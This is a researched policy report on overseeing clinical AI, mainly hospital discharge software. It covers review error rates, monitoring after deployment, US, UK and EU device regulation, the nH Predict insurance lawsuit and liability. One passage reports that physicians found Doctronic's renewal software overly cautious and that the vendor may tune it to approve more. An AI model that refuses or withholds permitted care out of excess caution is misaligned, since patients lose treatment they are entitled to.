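In the earlier discharge example, review stopped being worthwhile at an error rate of about 1%. To show that the rate is below 1%, a hospital would need 300 cases in which reviewers find no errors if the reviewers are perfect, or 500 if they catch 60% of errors. But that example assumed an average harm of £10,000 per error. If some errors kill patients, a hospital may want to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, which takes 5,000 such cases with reviewers who catch 60% of errors.

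Reviewing 5,000 discharges would also cost £285,000, at the earlier figure of £57 per case for the reviewer's time and the patient's wait. Review would catch three errors and prevent £30,000 of harm if the software's true error rate were 0.1%, or catch 90 errors and prevent £900,000 of harm if it were 3%. Because the hospital does not know the true rate in advance, it has good reason to collect as many cases as possible during silent running, when nobody waits for an extra review.

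### Why later cases may differ

A clean record applies only to the patients, software and working conditions that produced it. Doctronic's application to the state cited a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, where the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. In the live pilot, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommended renewals. The comparison shows how poorly an agreement rate can carry over from one setting to another. It does not show that the software got worse, because the tasks were different.

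The software may also change after its record is compiled. Doctronic's other co-founder said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found it overly cautious. Some patients would then avoid a wait, but the clean cases came from the more cautious version. The company also hopes to add injectable drugs. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor quoted by TechTarget, calls this risk "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes after approval with less scrutiny than it faced at the start.

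Conditions in a hospital would also change. Staff might supervise discharge software closely in June and leave it to act alone in January, when the wards are full. Trials also tend to start with the simplest patients. A hospital should therefore return to full review, at least temporarily, when it adds a new kind of patient or installs a version of the software that decides differently.

British policy is moving towards oversight that continues after approval. The first chapter of the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published in September, covers "proportionate lifecycle regulation", meaning scrutiny that matches the risk and lasts as long as the product is in use. The commission's chairs, a hospital doctor and a GP, write that people want accountability to stay clear and that trust in AI has to be earned.

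### When to step back

Under Utah's rules for pilots like Nolla's, a company must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours. The AI then stops acting alone, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. This rule is sensible for a few hundred acne patients but would need adjusting for a large hospital. If software discharged 1,000 patients a month and the hospital had accepted a serious-error rate of 1 in 1,000, at least one serious error would occur in 63% of months even when the software performed as expected.

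Staff should investigate each of those errors, but the hospital could wait until there are four in a month before fully returning to review. Chance alone would cause that in about 2% of months. If the error rate rose to 5 in 1,000, the hospital would reach the limit in the first month about 73% of the time, provided it learned of every error.

Sampled audits would miss some serious errors. Suppose staff audit 100 of 1,000 monthly discharges and catch 60% of the serious errors in the sample. If 1% of discharges had such an error, ten patients a month would be affected, but the audit would find no errors in 55% of months. Doctronic's agreement requires review of every renewal for 1,000 patients in the second phase, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. With one renewal per patient, finding no errors would rule out an error rate above 0.3% if every renewal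 were reviewed, but only above 3% if 10% were reviewed.

Returning to full review also requires people who can take over. AHRQ notes that when autopilots turned pilots into supervisors in the 1970s and 1980s, some pilots lost manual skills. A hospital that had let software discharge a third of its patients for two years might no longer have enough doctors on the rota to review them all, and those doctors would be out of practice. The hospital should have doctors keep handling some discharges themselves and rehearse the return to full review.

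### What to monitor after deployment

AHRQ advises hospitals to define what counts as an AI-related safety event, give frontline staff a way to flag worrying output, and compare the software's performance with the vendor's figures and the first local tests. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance recommending continued monitoring in proportion to risk and voluntary, confidential reporting of safety events. Shared reporting could also let hospitals pool their cases. Thirty hospitals with 100 clean cases each would have 3,000 in total, if they use the same version of the software in similar patients.

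For discharge software, five measures would cover most of the failures described so far.

The hospital can compare the software's unedited output with the final record only if it saves each draft or recommendation before anyone changes it, along with the software's version number.

If doctors reject fewer recommendations over time, the hospital can plant errors among them to help tell whether the software has improved or the doctors have stopped checking. Doctors should also review some patients the software did not recommend for discharge, because it can miss people who are well enough to leave, and those misses give doctors nothing to override.

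Readmissions and deaths matter most but reveal problems slowly. If a hospital discharges 1,000 patients a month and 10% normally return within 30 days, chance alone would usually produce about 81 to 119 readmissions a month. Ten extra readmissions a month from unsafe discharges would be hard to distinguish from that variation. Over a year they would add 120 to an expected 1,200, which is more than chance would usually explain. Staff should therefore read the records of patients who return or die within the first few days without waiting for the monthly total to rise.

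A program can count how many potassium results arrive each hour and how often each safety rule blocks a discharge. If either count drops sharply, the software should stop acting until somebody finds out why. Staff also need to check the trend over months, because the thyroid reminders in Boston disappeared too gradually to trigger an alarm for a sudden drop.

**Performance by patient group.** A good average can hide poor results for a small group. If 5% of 3,000 clean discharges involved patients who needed an interpreter, the hospital has only 150 such cases, and the upper limit for that group is 2%, compared with 0.1% for all 3,000. The hospital could let the software act alone for groups with enough evidence and keep full review for the rest. NICE did this for DERM when it required a professional to check the results of people with black or brown skin. Patients who still need review would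 wait longer than others, so the hospital would also need to measure their delays and assign enough staff to review their cases.

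## When the software is regulated as a medical device

Whatever evidence a hospital collects itself, the company that sells the software may also have to satisfy a regulator, depending on whether the law counts the software as a medical device. The manufacturer of a device has to control its risks and report serious incidents, and for higher-risk devices somebody outside the company checks the evidence before sale. These duties do not apply to other software. In the United States, Britain and the European Union, whether software counts as a device depends on what the manufacturer intends it to do, and often on whether a clinician reviews the output first.

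### Four criteria in American law

In 2016 Congress removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a device, as the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. To qualify, the software has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
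2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these criteria in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it revised in January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the text, including its many examples. The revision keeps much of the earlier policy, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a briefing by another law firm, concludes that it is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

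The first criterion can rule out software that analyzes repeated measurements, as well as software that analyzes scans, because repeated measurements can count as a "pattern". A single potassium result or a routine set of vital signs counts as medical information. The FDA's examples of devices include software that reads hourly oxygen and heart-rate measurements to detect deterioration, and software that uses a day's troponin tests to estimate the size of a heart attack. Its examples of software that is not a device include a program that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluids.

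A discharge tool would therefore probably pass this criterion if it tracked the 82-year-old's potassium daily, but it would fail if it tracked her oxygen hourly. A developer could avoid regulation by using only her latest oxygen reading, although the trend would be more useful to a doctor deciding whether to discharge her.

Under the third criterion, software that gives a doctor a list of treatments, even a ranked one, can be exempt, but software that gives one specific answer fails because the FDA treats it as a directive. Since January, however, the FDA's policy has been to use "enforcement discretion" when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The software is still legally a device, but the agency does not plan to enforce the rules against it.

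One of the FDA's examples is software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway, either conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon, for a professional to review. The allowance does not cover the same software if it handles back pain after an accident, when a patient may need immediate treatment. According to the National Law Review, the FDA has not explained how it will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one.

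### Independent review and automation bias

The fourth criterion is the most closely related to human oversight. The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, its inputs, how they built and tested the algorithm, and how well it performed. The output should also show the clinician what is known and unknown about the individual patient, including missing data.

Software can be regulated as a medical device even if a doctor signs off on its recommendations. In one of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and the doctor has plenty of time to decide. It is still a device because the doctor can't see which information it used or which variables influenced its suggestions. The Oxford model, which uses 200 features to score patients, would need a clear explanation of each score to avoid being regulated as a device.

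The FDA also accounts for automation bias, which includes both following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. The agency reasons that this bias gets worse in urgent situations, when there is no time to consider other information, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device even though a clinician decides how to respond.

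This is a sensible rule for emergencies but much weaker for routine work, since bad advice misled even the unhurried doctors in the Pakistani trial. The FDA's test is whether a clinician could check the recommendation, but clinicians who have the time and information to do so may not. The guidance mentions usability testing only as something developers may need "in some cases".

### Three discharge tools

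The table applies the criteria to three imaginary tools for hospital staff. The FDA might reach different conclusions about a real product.

| Criterion | Forecasts who will leave in the next seven days | Recommends discharge now | Places the discharge order itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Passes if it uses single results and routine observations | The same, but fails if it analyses hourly oxygen readings | The same |
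| Uses medical information | Passes | Passes | Doubtful, because it also acts |
| Supports a professional's decision | Passes if it informs planning and does not direct care | Probably fails, because it gives one specific answer | Fails, because it replaces the decision |
| Professional can review the basis | Passes if staff can see how it reached the forecast | Depends on the explanation and the time available | Fails, because nobody reviews the case |
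| **Likely status** | **Not a device** | **A device, possibly with enforcement discretion** | **A device** |

The seven-day forecast may also qualify under a separate exemption for administrative software, which covers tasks such as scheduling and managing admissions. That exemption would fit a bed manager's count of expected discharges better than a date that doctors use to plan one patient's care. A shorter forecast is harder to classify. The FDA's allowance covers some software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but not software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Going home is not an emergency, so a 24-hour discharge forecast may still be exempt, but it comes close to recommending discharge now.

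The closest example in the guidance to the second tool may be an algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major stroke centre. The FDA treats it as a device because its answer is specific and urgent. A ward doctor usually has longer to decide about a discharge, so the chronic back pain example is also relevant. But the allowance for a single appropriate option fits best when the decision is obvious. If one careful doctor would send the 82-year-old home today and another would keep her until tomorrow, there are two appropriate options, and a recommendation has the most influence in such cases.

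The manufacturer could instead have the software list three options: home today, home today with a nurse's visit, or another night in hospital and a repeat potassium test. That might satisfy the third criterion without changing the model. The list could help a doctor think of the nurse's visit, but it might also make the doctor less critical, as lists of diagnoses did in the radiology experiment.

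The third tool may differ from the second by a single setting. The FDA would probably treat software that prepares a pended order much like software that makes a recommendation, but the same software is a device if it signs the order. Software that discharges a patient unless someone cancels within two hours would probably be a device too, since nobody has to look at the case before it acts.

Software that helps prepare documents faces lighter regulation. The FDA's exempt examples include software that gathers care instructions, medication needs and follow-up instructions to help a professional assemble discharge papers, provided that the professional can review the basis for its output. A language model that drafts a whole summary does more than gather instructions, and it is unclear from this example how much more software can do and still be exempt.

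### The FDA's paper on generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new content such as text or images. On its web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency stresses that the paper is not guidance, changes no policy, and does not address whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

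Few products have tested the current rules. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. By this account, a language model conducts the conversation while a fixed protocol determines what happens.

The FDA proposes to judge risk on two axes. One is how independently the software acts. At the low end it gives information, such as a heart-risk score. It may then direct someone towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The other axis is how serious the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. Innolitics gives these examples from the paper:

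| What the software does | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Suggests hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Advises whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

A seven-day discharge forecast would rank low on the first axis. A "discharge now" recommendation would rank higher, a pended discharge order higher still, and automatic discharge highest. The last three could all rank as severe on the second axis, because a patient with a potassium of 6.9 may die if she is discharged, whichever tool was used.

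Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that software output can be more or less directive. The FDA would look at what the output does in practice, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make strong advice less directive. The agency would also count advice as an error whether it was too cautious or not cautious enough. A chatbot that sent every caller to the emergency department would do harm, and by the same reasoning so would a discharge tool that kept every patient in hospital.

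The FDA's competency-based approach to testing borrows from how medicine assesses doctors. Medical schools and licensing boards can't test a doctor on every possible patient, so they test knowledge and skills, then watch the doctor at work. Developers would first test the finished product, not just the language model inside it, on up to ten elements. Several of these match the weaknesses of discharge software, including false confidence, failure to ask for missing information, inconsistent answers to the same case, and acting without a human checkpoint before an irreversible step.

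Developers would then confirm the results in increasingly realistic conditions. They could use past patient data, run the software silently, have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge its work on real cases, or run a prospective study. Not every product would need a prospective study. The FDA suggests comparing the software with an expert panel or a median clinician. According to Digital Health Insights, the agency would also consider testing "the clinician and device working together as a human-AI team" if that is how hospitals will use the product.

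The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could predict. But monitoring finds an error only after it has affected a patient. That may be acceptable for a draft letter that a doctor will read, but much less so for automatic discharge, where a sampled audit may miss the error.

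### Objections and the plan for 2027

The FDA received more than 500 comments, which offered widely varying advice according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists. The comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, is among the most detailed published criticisms. The Chamber is the largest American business federation, and its members include device manufacturers and AI developers. It supports the two axes as a concept but objects mainly that the FDA gives no objective criteria for placing a product on either one. For example, if discharge software displays "This patient meets the usual criteria for going home," one reviewer could call that information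 and another could call it direction.

The Chamber also worries that sharp lines between categories will lead manufacturers to design their products around those lines instead of reducing the risk, if a small change in wording greatly reduces the regulatory burden. This is a strong argument, and it also applies to the existing guidance, under which turning one recommendation into a list of three can change a product's status.

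A related objection is that the grid could become a new classification system without any change in the law. The FDA already sorts devices into Classes I, II and III by risk, and the discussion paper does not explain how the grid relates to those classes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes the same gap and adds that the discussion paper leaves open which functions are devices.

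The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests that software has a general, human-like ability. It would prefer that each product be tested on its intended tasks. This seems right for discharge, since a model can do well on tests of medical knowledge and still fail to flag that nobody has recorded who is at home. The practical difference may be small, though, because the FDA would choose the test elements according to each product's use.

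Finally, the Chamber wants the assessment of consequences to take into account anyone who reviews the output before it affects the patient, including the reviewer's qualifications. A reviewer reduces risk, but qualifications are a poor measure of how much. In the paediatric trial, doctors who were entitled to sign the documents still missed wrong abbreviations.

*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA's priorities for its 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027, include draft guidance on generative AI. The agency also plans to finalise its January 2025 draft guidance on how manufacturers of AI devices should apply for authorisation and manage their products after release. A draft on generative AI would still have to go through consultation. Covington notes that the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019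 and key guidance followed only years later. Congress could also act. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that a senator has released a draft bill to give the agency new powers over AI.

### Britain's line between drafting and deciding

The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (July 2026) gives guidance on tools that turn speech into text or other outputs. One of its examples is a product that drafts a discharge summary from the patient's record and transcripts of conversations, for a clinician to review and edit. The MHRA does not consider this product a medical device, provided the manufacturer does not intend it to produce new information that affects clinical decisions. NHS England nevertheless treats the summary tool at Chelsea and Westminster as a Class I device.

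An agent that saves its notes without review, decides which follow-up tests the patient needs, and orders them is also a medical device. Software that decided on and carried out discharges itself would almost certainly be one too, and a tool that recommended discharges to a doctor could be.

Marketing can also determine whether software is a medical device. The MHRA describes two products that summarise conversations in the same way, but only the one whose manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" is a device. A product that suggests diagnoses is a device even if the screen warns users not to rely on them.

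The Royal College of Physicians, which calls such tools "inference machines", objects that summarising is a form of judgement because the software selects what is important enough to include. It also argues that similar products may face different rules because of how companies market them, and that responsibility for errors will fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals. The guidance departs from earlier NHS policy. In October 2025, suppliers of these tools needed Class I status to join an NHS registry, according to the NHS's *Latest news*.

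The omissions in the Stanford drafts support the college's first point. Registration as a Class I device would not prevent such errors, but it would require manufacturers to monitor their products and report serious incidents to the MHRA. The regulator might then learn, for example, that the same omission was occurring at 20 hospitals.

Other critics, quoted in BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, complain that the MHRA is relying on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. The MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, argues in Health Business' *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology* that hospitals wanted a clear answer and that lighter rules will speed up the use of low-risk tools. The technology industry's trade body, techUK, welcomed the clarity in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026).

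If a product is a device, the next step is to decide its class. Great Britain still uses rules from an older EU directive, which put much diagnostic software in Class I or IIa. Software is in Class IIa if it gives a diagnosis or decisive information for one, and it then needs certification by an outside body. Northern Ireland follows current EU law, which can put the same product in a higher class.

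### European classes and possible harm

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 classifies software mainly by the harm that a decision based on it could cause. Its Rule 11 puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in Class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body's processes is in Class IIa or IIb, and all other medical device software is in Class I.

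Read literally, Rule 11 would put almost any software that recommends discharge in Class III, because sending the wrong patient home can be fatal. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the EU's national regulators, makes the rule less strict by also basing the class on how much the software contributes to the decision.

| Role of the software | Patient in a serious condition | Patient in a critical condition |
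|---|---|---|
| Informs the clinician's decision | Class IIa | Class IIa |
| Drives the decision | Class IIa | Class IIb |
| Makes the diagnosis or determines treatment | Class IIb | Class III |

A tool that advised a doctor on whether to discharge a patient recovering from pneumonia would probably be in Class IIa, and one that discharged the patient by itself would be in Class IIb or III. Unlike in the United States, a tool that informs treatment decisions still needs certification by an outside body. A forecast used only to plan beds would probably not be a device. Software that drafts summaries is harder to classify, because the group's guidance excludes software that only stores, transmits or retrieves records, but a language model also selects and rewords their contents.

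The rules may soon become lighter. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the regulation to rewrite Rule 11 and put some software in lower classes. The change can take effect only if the European Parliament and the EU's member governments agree on a text. The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for some medical AI.

### Credit for review that nobody has measured

All three systems reduce the regulatory burden on a manufacturer if a clinician decides whether to act on the software's output. In the United States and Britain this can remove the product from device regulation, and in the EU it can lower its risk class. None generally requires the manufacturer to show how many errors the clinician will catch.

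Suppose one company's software makes a serious error in 5% of its discharge recommendations, and doctors catch 27% of those errors, as they did with wrong abbreviations in the paediatric trial. About 37 of every 1,000 recommendations would then lead to unsafe discharges. A second company's software discharges patients by itself and makes a serious error 1% of the time, or 10 per 1,000. The second product is plainly a device, but the first could be exempt in the United States if it presents a list of options and shows the basis for them, even though it results in almost four times as many unsafe discharges.

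Some credit for review is still justified. If the doctors caught 82% of the first product's errors, only 9 unsafe discharges would go ahead, slightly fewer than with the second product. Fully regulating every drafting tool as a device would also make hospitals wait longer for software that may write better summaries than their own doctors, and some staff would use chatbots on their phones in the meantime.

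Regulators could keep the lighter treatment for software whose output clinicians review, but require evidence that the clinicians catch its errors. A manufacturer that relies on review could plant known errors in realistic cases, have clinicians work through them at the pace of an ordinary shift, and report how many errors of each type they catch. The FDA's idea of testing the clinician and the software as a team could include such tests, if the final guidance applies it to products that now avoid regulation because someone signs off on their output.

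## Who must make the decision, and who answers for an error

Device regulation mainly governs the company that makes the software. Hospitals and insurers that use it must follow other laws, some of which require a human decision whether or not the software is a device.

### European law

Most of the strict duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply only to "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs certification by an outside body. A tool that advises doctors on discharge would therefore probably be high-risk, while a Class I drafting tool would not.

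Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system. A hospital would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would also have to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend it if it seemed dangerous.

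For a discharge tool, this might mean that the screen shows the age of each test result and the hospital trains named doctors who can refuse a recommendation. Neither article requires a person to approve every case, so software that discharged patients by itself might comply if staff could monitor and stop it. The point about automation bias is also weaker than it sounds, because bad advice misled doctors in the Pakistani trial despite their training.

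These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. These systems include emergency triage software. For AI in medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. If adopted, the European Commission's proposed revision of the device rules would stop most of the high-risk duties from applying directly to medical devices.

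Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Discharge from hospital would almost certainly count. There are exceptions, but they cover decisions that use health data only if the hospital has the patient's explicit consent or relies on a law that serves a substantial public interest.

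Adding a signature doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. Under guidance that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a December 2023 case about Schufa, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a discharge score that ward doctors nearly always follow.

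### British law and NHS safety standards

Britain loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected about the decisions and let them object and ask for a human to intervene. This makes less difference to hospitals than to banks, because the stricter rule still covers decisions that use health data. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can define that phrase further in regulations.

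An NHS hospital that wanted software to discharge patients without review would therefore probably need each patient's explicit consent, unless Parliament passed a law allowing it. Consent must be freely given, and the 82-year-old with pneumonia might reasonably feel she had little choice if she could either accept the software's decision and leave now or wait until tomorrow for a doctor.

England also has two mandatory safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. Both require a clinician trained in risk management to oversee a log of hazards and the measures that control them. Neither requires a human decision in every case, but a hospital that lists "a doctor checks the draft" as its protection against a wrong dose should be able to show that doctors catch wrong doses.

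### American hospital rules and state laws

American hospitals must meet certain conditions to treat patients under Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. One condition requires a nurse, social worker or other qualified person to develop the discharge plan or supervise the work. The hospital must also reassess the patient regularly in case the plan needs to change. Software could draft the plan, but carrying out a 06:00 recommendation at 10:00 without looking at the patient again would be hard to reconcile with the duty to reassess. Another condition requires a practitioner responsible for the patient to authenticate every order.

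Medicare patients can also appeal a discharge. A patient who does so by the end of the day of discharge can usually stay until an independent reviewer decides, paying only her normal share of the costs for the extra time. This protects patients who think they are leaving too soon, but a patient with a potassium of 6.9 may feel well enough to go and not appeal.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, regulates health insurers. It allows only a doctor or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue to refuse, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Any AI the insurer uses must take account of the patient's own history, not only data about a group. The law does not cover a hospital's decision to discharge a patient.

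Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, applies more directly to hospital work. It allows practitioners to use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment if they review the records it creates according to the Texas Medical Board's standards and tell patients they use it. Penalties run from $5,000 for a negligent violation to $250,000 for a deliberate one committed for financial gain.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge those laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the California and Texas laws stand unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

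### nH Predict

The most contested American case concerns the insurer UnitedHealth Group. Many older patients go to a skilled nursing facility for rehabilitation after a hospital stay. If they have Medicare Advantage, a private plan that replaces ordinary Medicare, their insurer decides how long to pay for that care. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, uses software called nH Predict to estimate how long each patient will stay.

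Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023 his estate and other patients sued, alleging that the company used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors to refuse care. Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, sets out the allegations in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

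He reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day prediction, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to the average across many patients, staff could keep one patient longer and still meet it only by shortening the stays of others.

The best-known allegation is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. According to Potter, this is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If there were 100,000 refusals, 200 patients would appeal and 180 would win. Nobody would have re-examined the other 99,800 refusals, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to nearly 100%. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which suggests that the rate is below 90%, but some of them may have been too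 ill to try.

UnitedHealth Group denies that nH Predict makes any decisions. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the software as a planning tool for care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals. They use it to prepare for a patient's needs at home and to help schedule their reviews of whether the patient still qualifies for cover. Coordinators can approve more days, but only a physician can refuse them, by applying Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 of these physicians.

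Both accounts could be partly true. A physician may make every refusal, but the prediction influences when a patient's case comes up for review. Coordinators who could be disciplined for long stays would also have a reason to refer patients to a physician around the predicted date. To judge how independent the physicians are, we would need to know how many cases each one reviews, how long they spend on each case and how often they grant more days.

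*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together cover 60% of Medicare Advantage members. It found that UnitedHealthcare's refusals rose after the insurer began using naviHealth. In 2020, UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay, and in 2022 it refused 22.7%. Its refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

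These figures fit the allegations but do not prove them. They cover requests for approval before care begins, while the lawsuit is mainly about when payment stops. UnitedHealth says its physicians never relied on nH Predict to refuse such requests, though its filing implies that coordinators used it in part of these reviews until May 2023.

Medicare's rules became more explicit in January 2024. Medicare Advantage insurers must now base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's own circumstances, including medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. The agency that runs Medicare explained in February 2024 that an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need to stay, but cannot end payment on the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient. Lokken's insurer stopped paying before the January 2024 rule took effect.

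In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims in the lawsuit because federal Medicare law overrides them, but two claims based on the insurance contract survived. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the main question is whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. A win for the patients would therefore not establish a general rule against such software, and an insurer could respond by changing what its documents promise.

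The March 2026 order requires the company to disclose how nH Predict works, though not its source code, whether it was designed to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company's internal AI board oversaw it. The company must also produce performance and disciplinary records, going back to November 2017, for the staff who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. These records could show whether staff were free to depart from the prediction.

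No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. Under the timetable in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The two sides also dispute damages. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed in August, the patients' lawyers argue that members overpaid for plans that promised human decisions. UnitedHealth wants to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator.

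### Who pays when a patient is harmed

Suppose the 82-year-old goes home with a potassium of 6.9 and her heart stops that evening. Her family could make a claim against the doctor, the hospital or the developer.

In England, a negligence claim against the doctor would succeed if the mistake caused the patient's death and no responsible body of doctors would have supported what the doctor did. If a doctor signed the discharge at 10:00 without looking at a result filed at 08:40, that might be fairly easy to prove. The hospital would normally pay, because employers are liable for their staff's negligence, but the doctor could still face the General Medical Council, which can end a medical career.

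If software discharged the patient without a doctor, the claim would probably focus on the hospital's decision to let it act without rereading the record. Hospitals also owe patients some duties that they cannot escape by delegating the work. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, discusses how these duties apply to AI in its July statement on liability.

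A claim against the developer is harder. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products even if they were not careless, but it was written for physical goods and probably does not cover stand-alone software. The family could still sue for negligence, but they would have to show what the developer did wrong. A hospital that paid compensation might try to recover the money from its supplier, but the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability 'gap' in AI health guidance* (2026) reports that AI suppliers sometimes limit or exclude their responsibility by contract.

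EU law is about to become more favourable to patients. A new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software. Developers can be liable for harmful updates as well as for the original product. A court can presume a likely defect if technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. In *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), Medical Protection expects the directive to apply in Northern Ireland too, so a patient in Belfast could have a stronger claim against a developer than a patient in London would.

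### Clinicians as a "liability sink"

Lawton, Morgan and Porter (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, and their colleagues warned that clinicians could absorb the blame for errors in systems they do not control. Medical Protection, a membership organisation that defends doctors against claims, makes the same argument. If a doctor follows a bad recommendation, the patient can sue the doctor. If the doctor rejects a good one and the patient comes to harm, the patient can sue over that too. The Taskforce's statement supports both halves of this argument. It concludes that professionals may be liable for using AI negligently and for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*

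Medical Protection gives two hypothetical cases. In one, software wrongly recommends more warfarin for a woman who has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. Her GP follows the advice and she has a serious bleed. In the other, software finds nothing wrong on a chest X-ray, and this reassures a radiologist, who misses a lung cancer. Medical Protection thinks the developer should share liability in both cases.

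These are not the strongest examples, because each doctor had enough information to catch the error. A GP should know that a stomach illness can strengthen warfarin's effect, and the radiologist looked at the X-ray. The argument is stronger when the software hides information the doctor needs, for instance by describing blood tests as normal when one is still pending, or when a hospital gives a doctor 60 discharges to approve in an hour.

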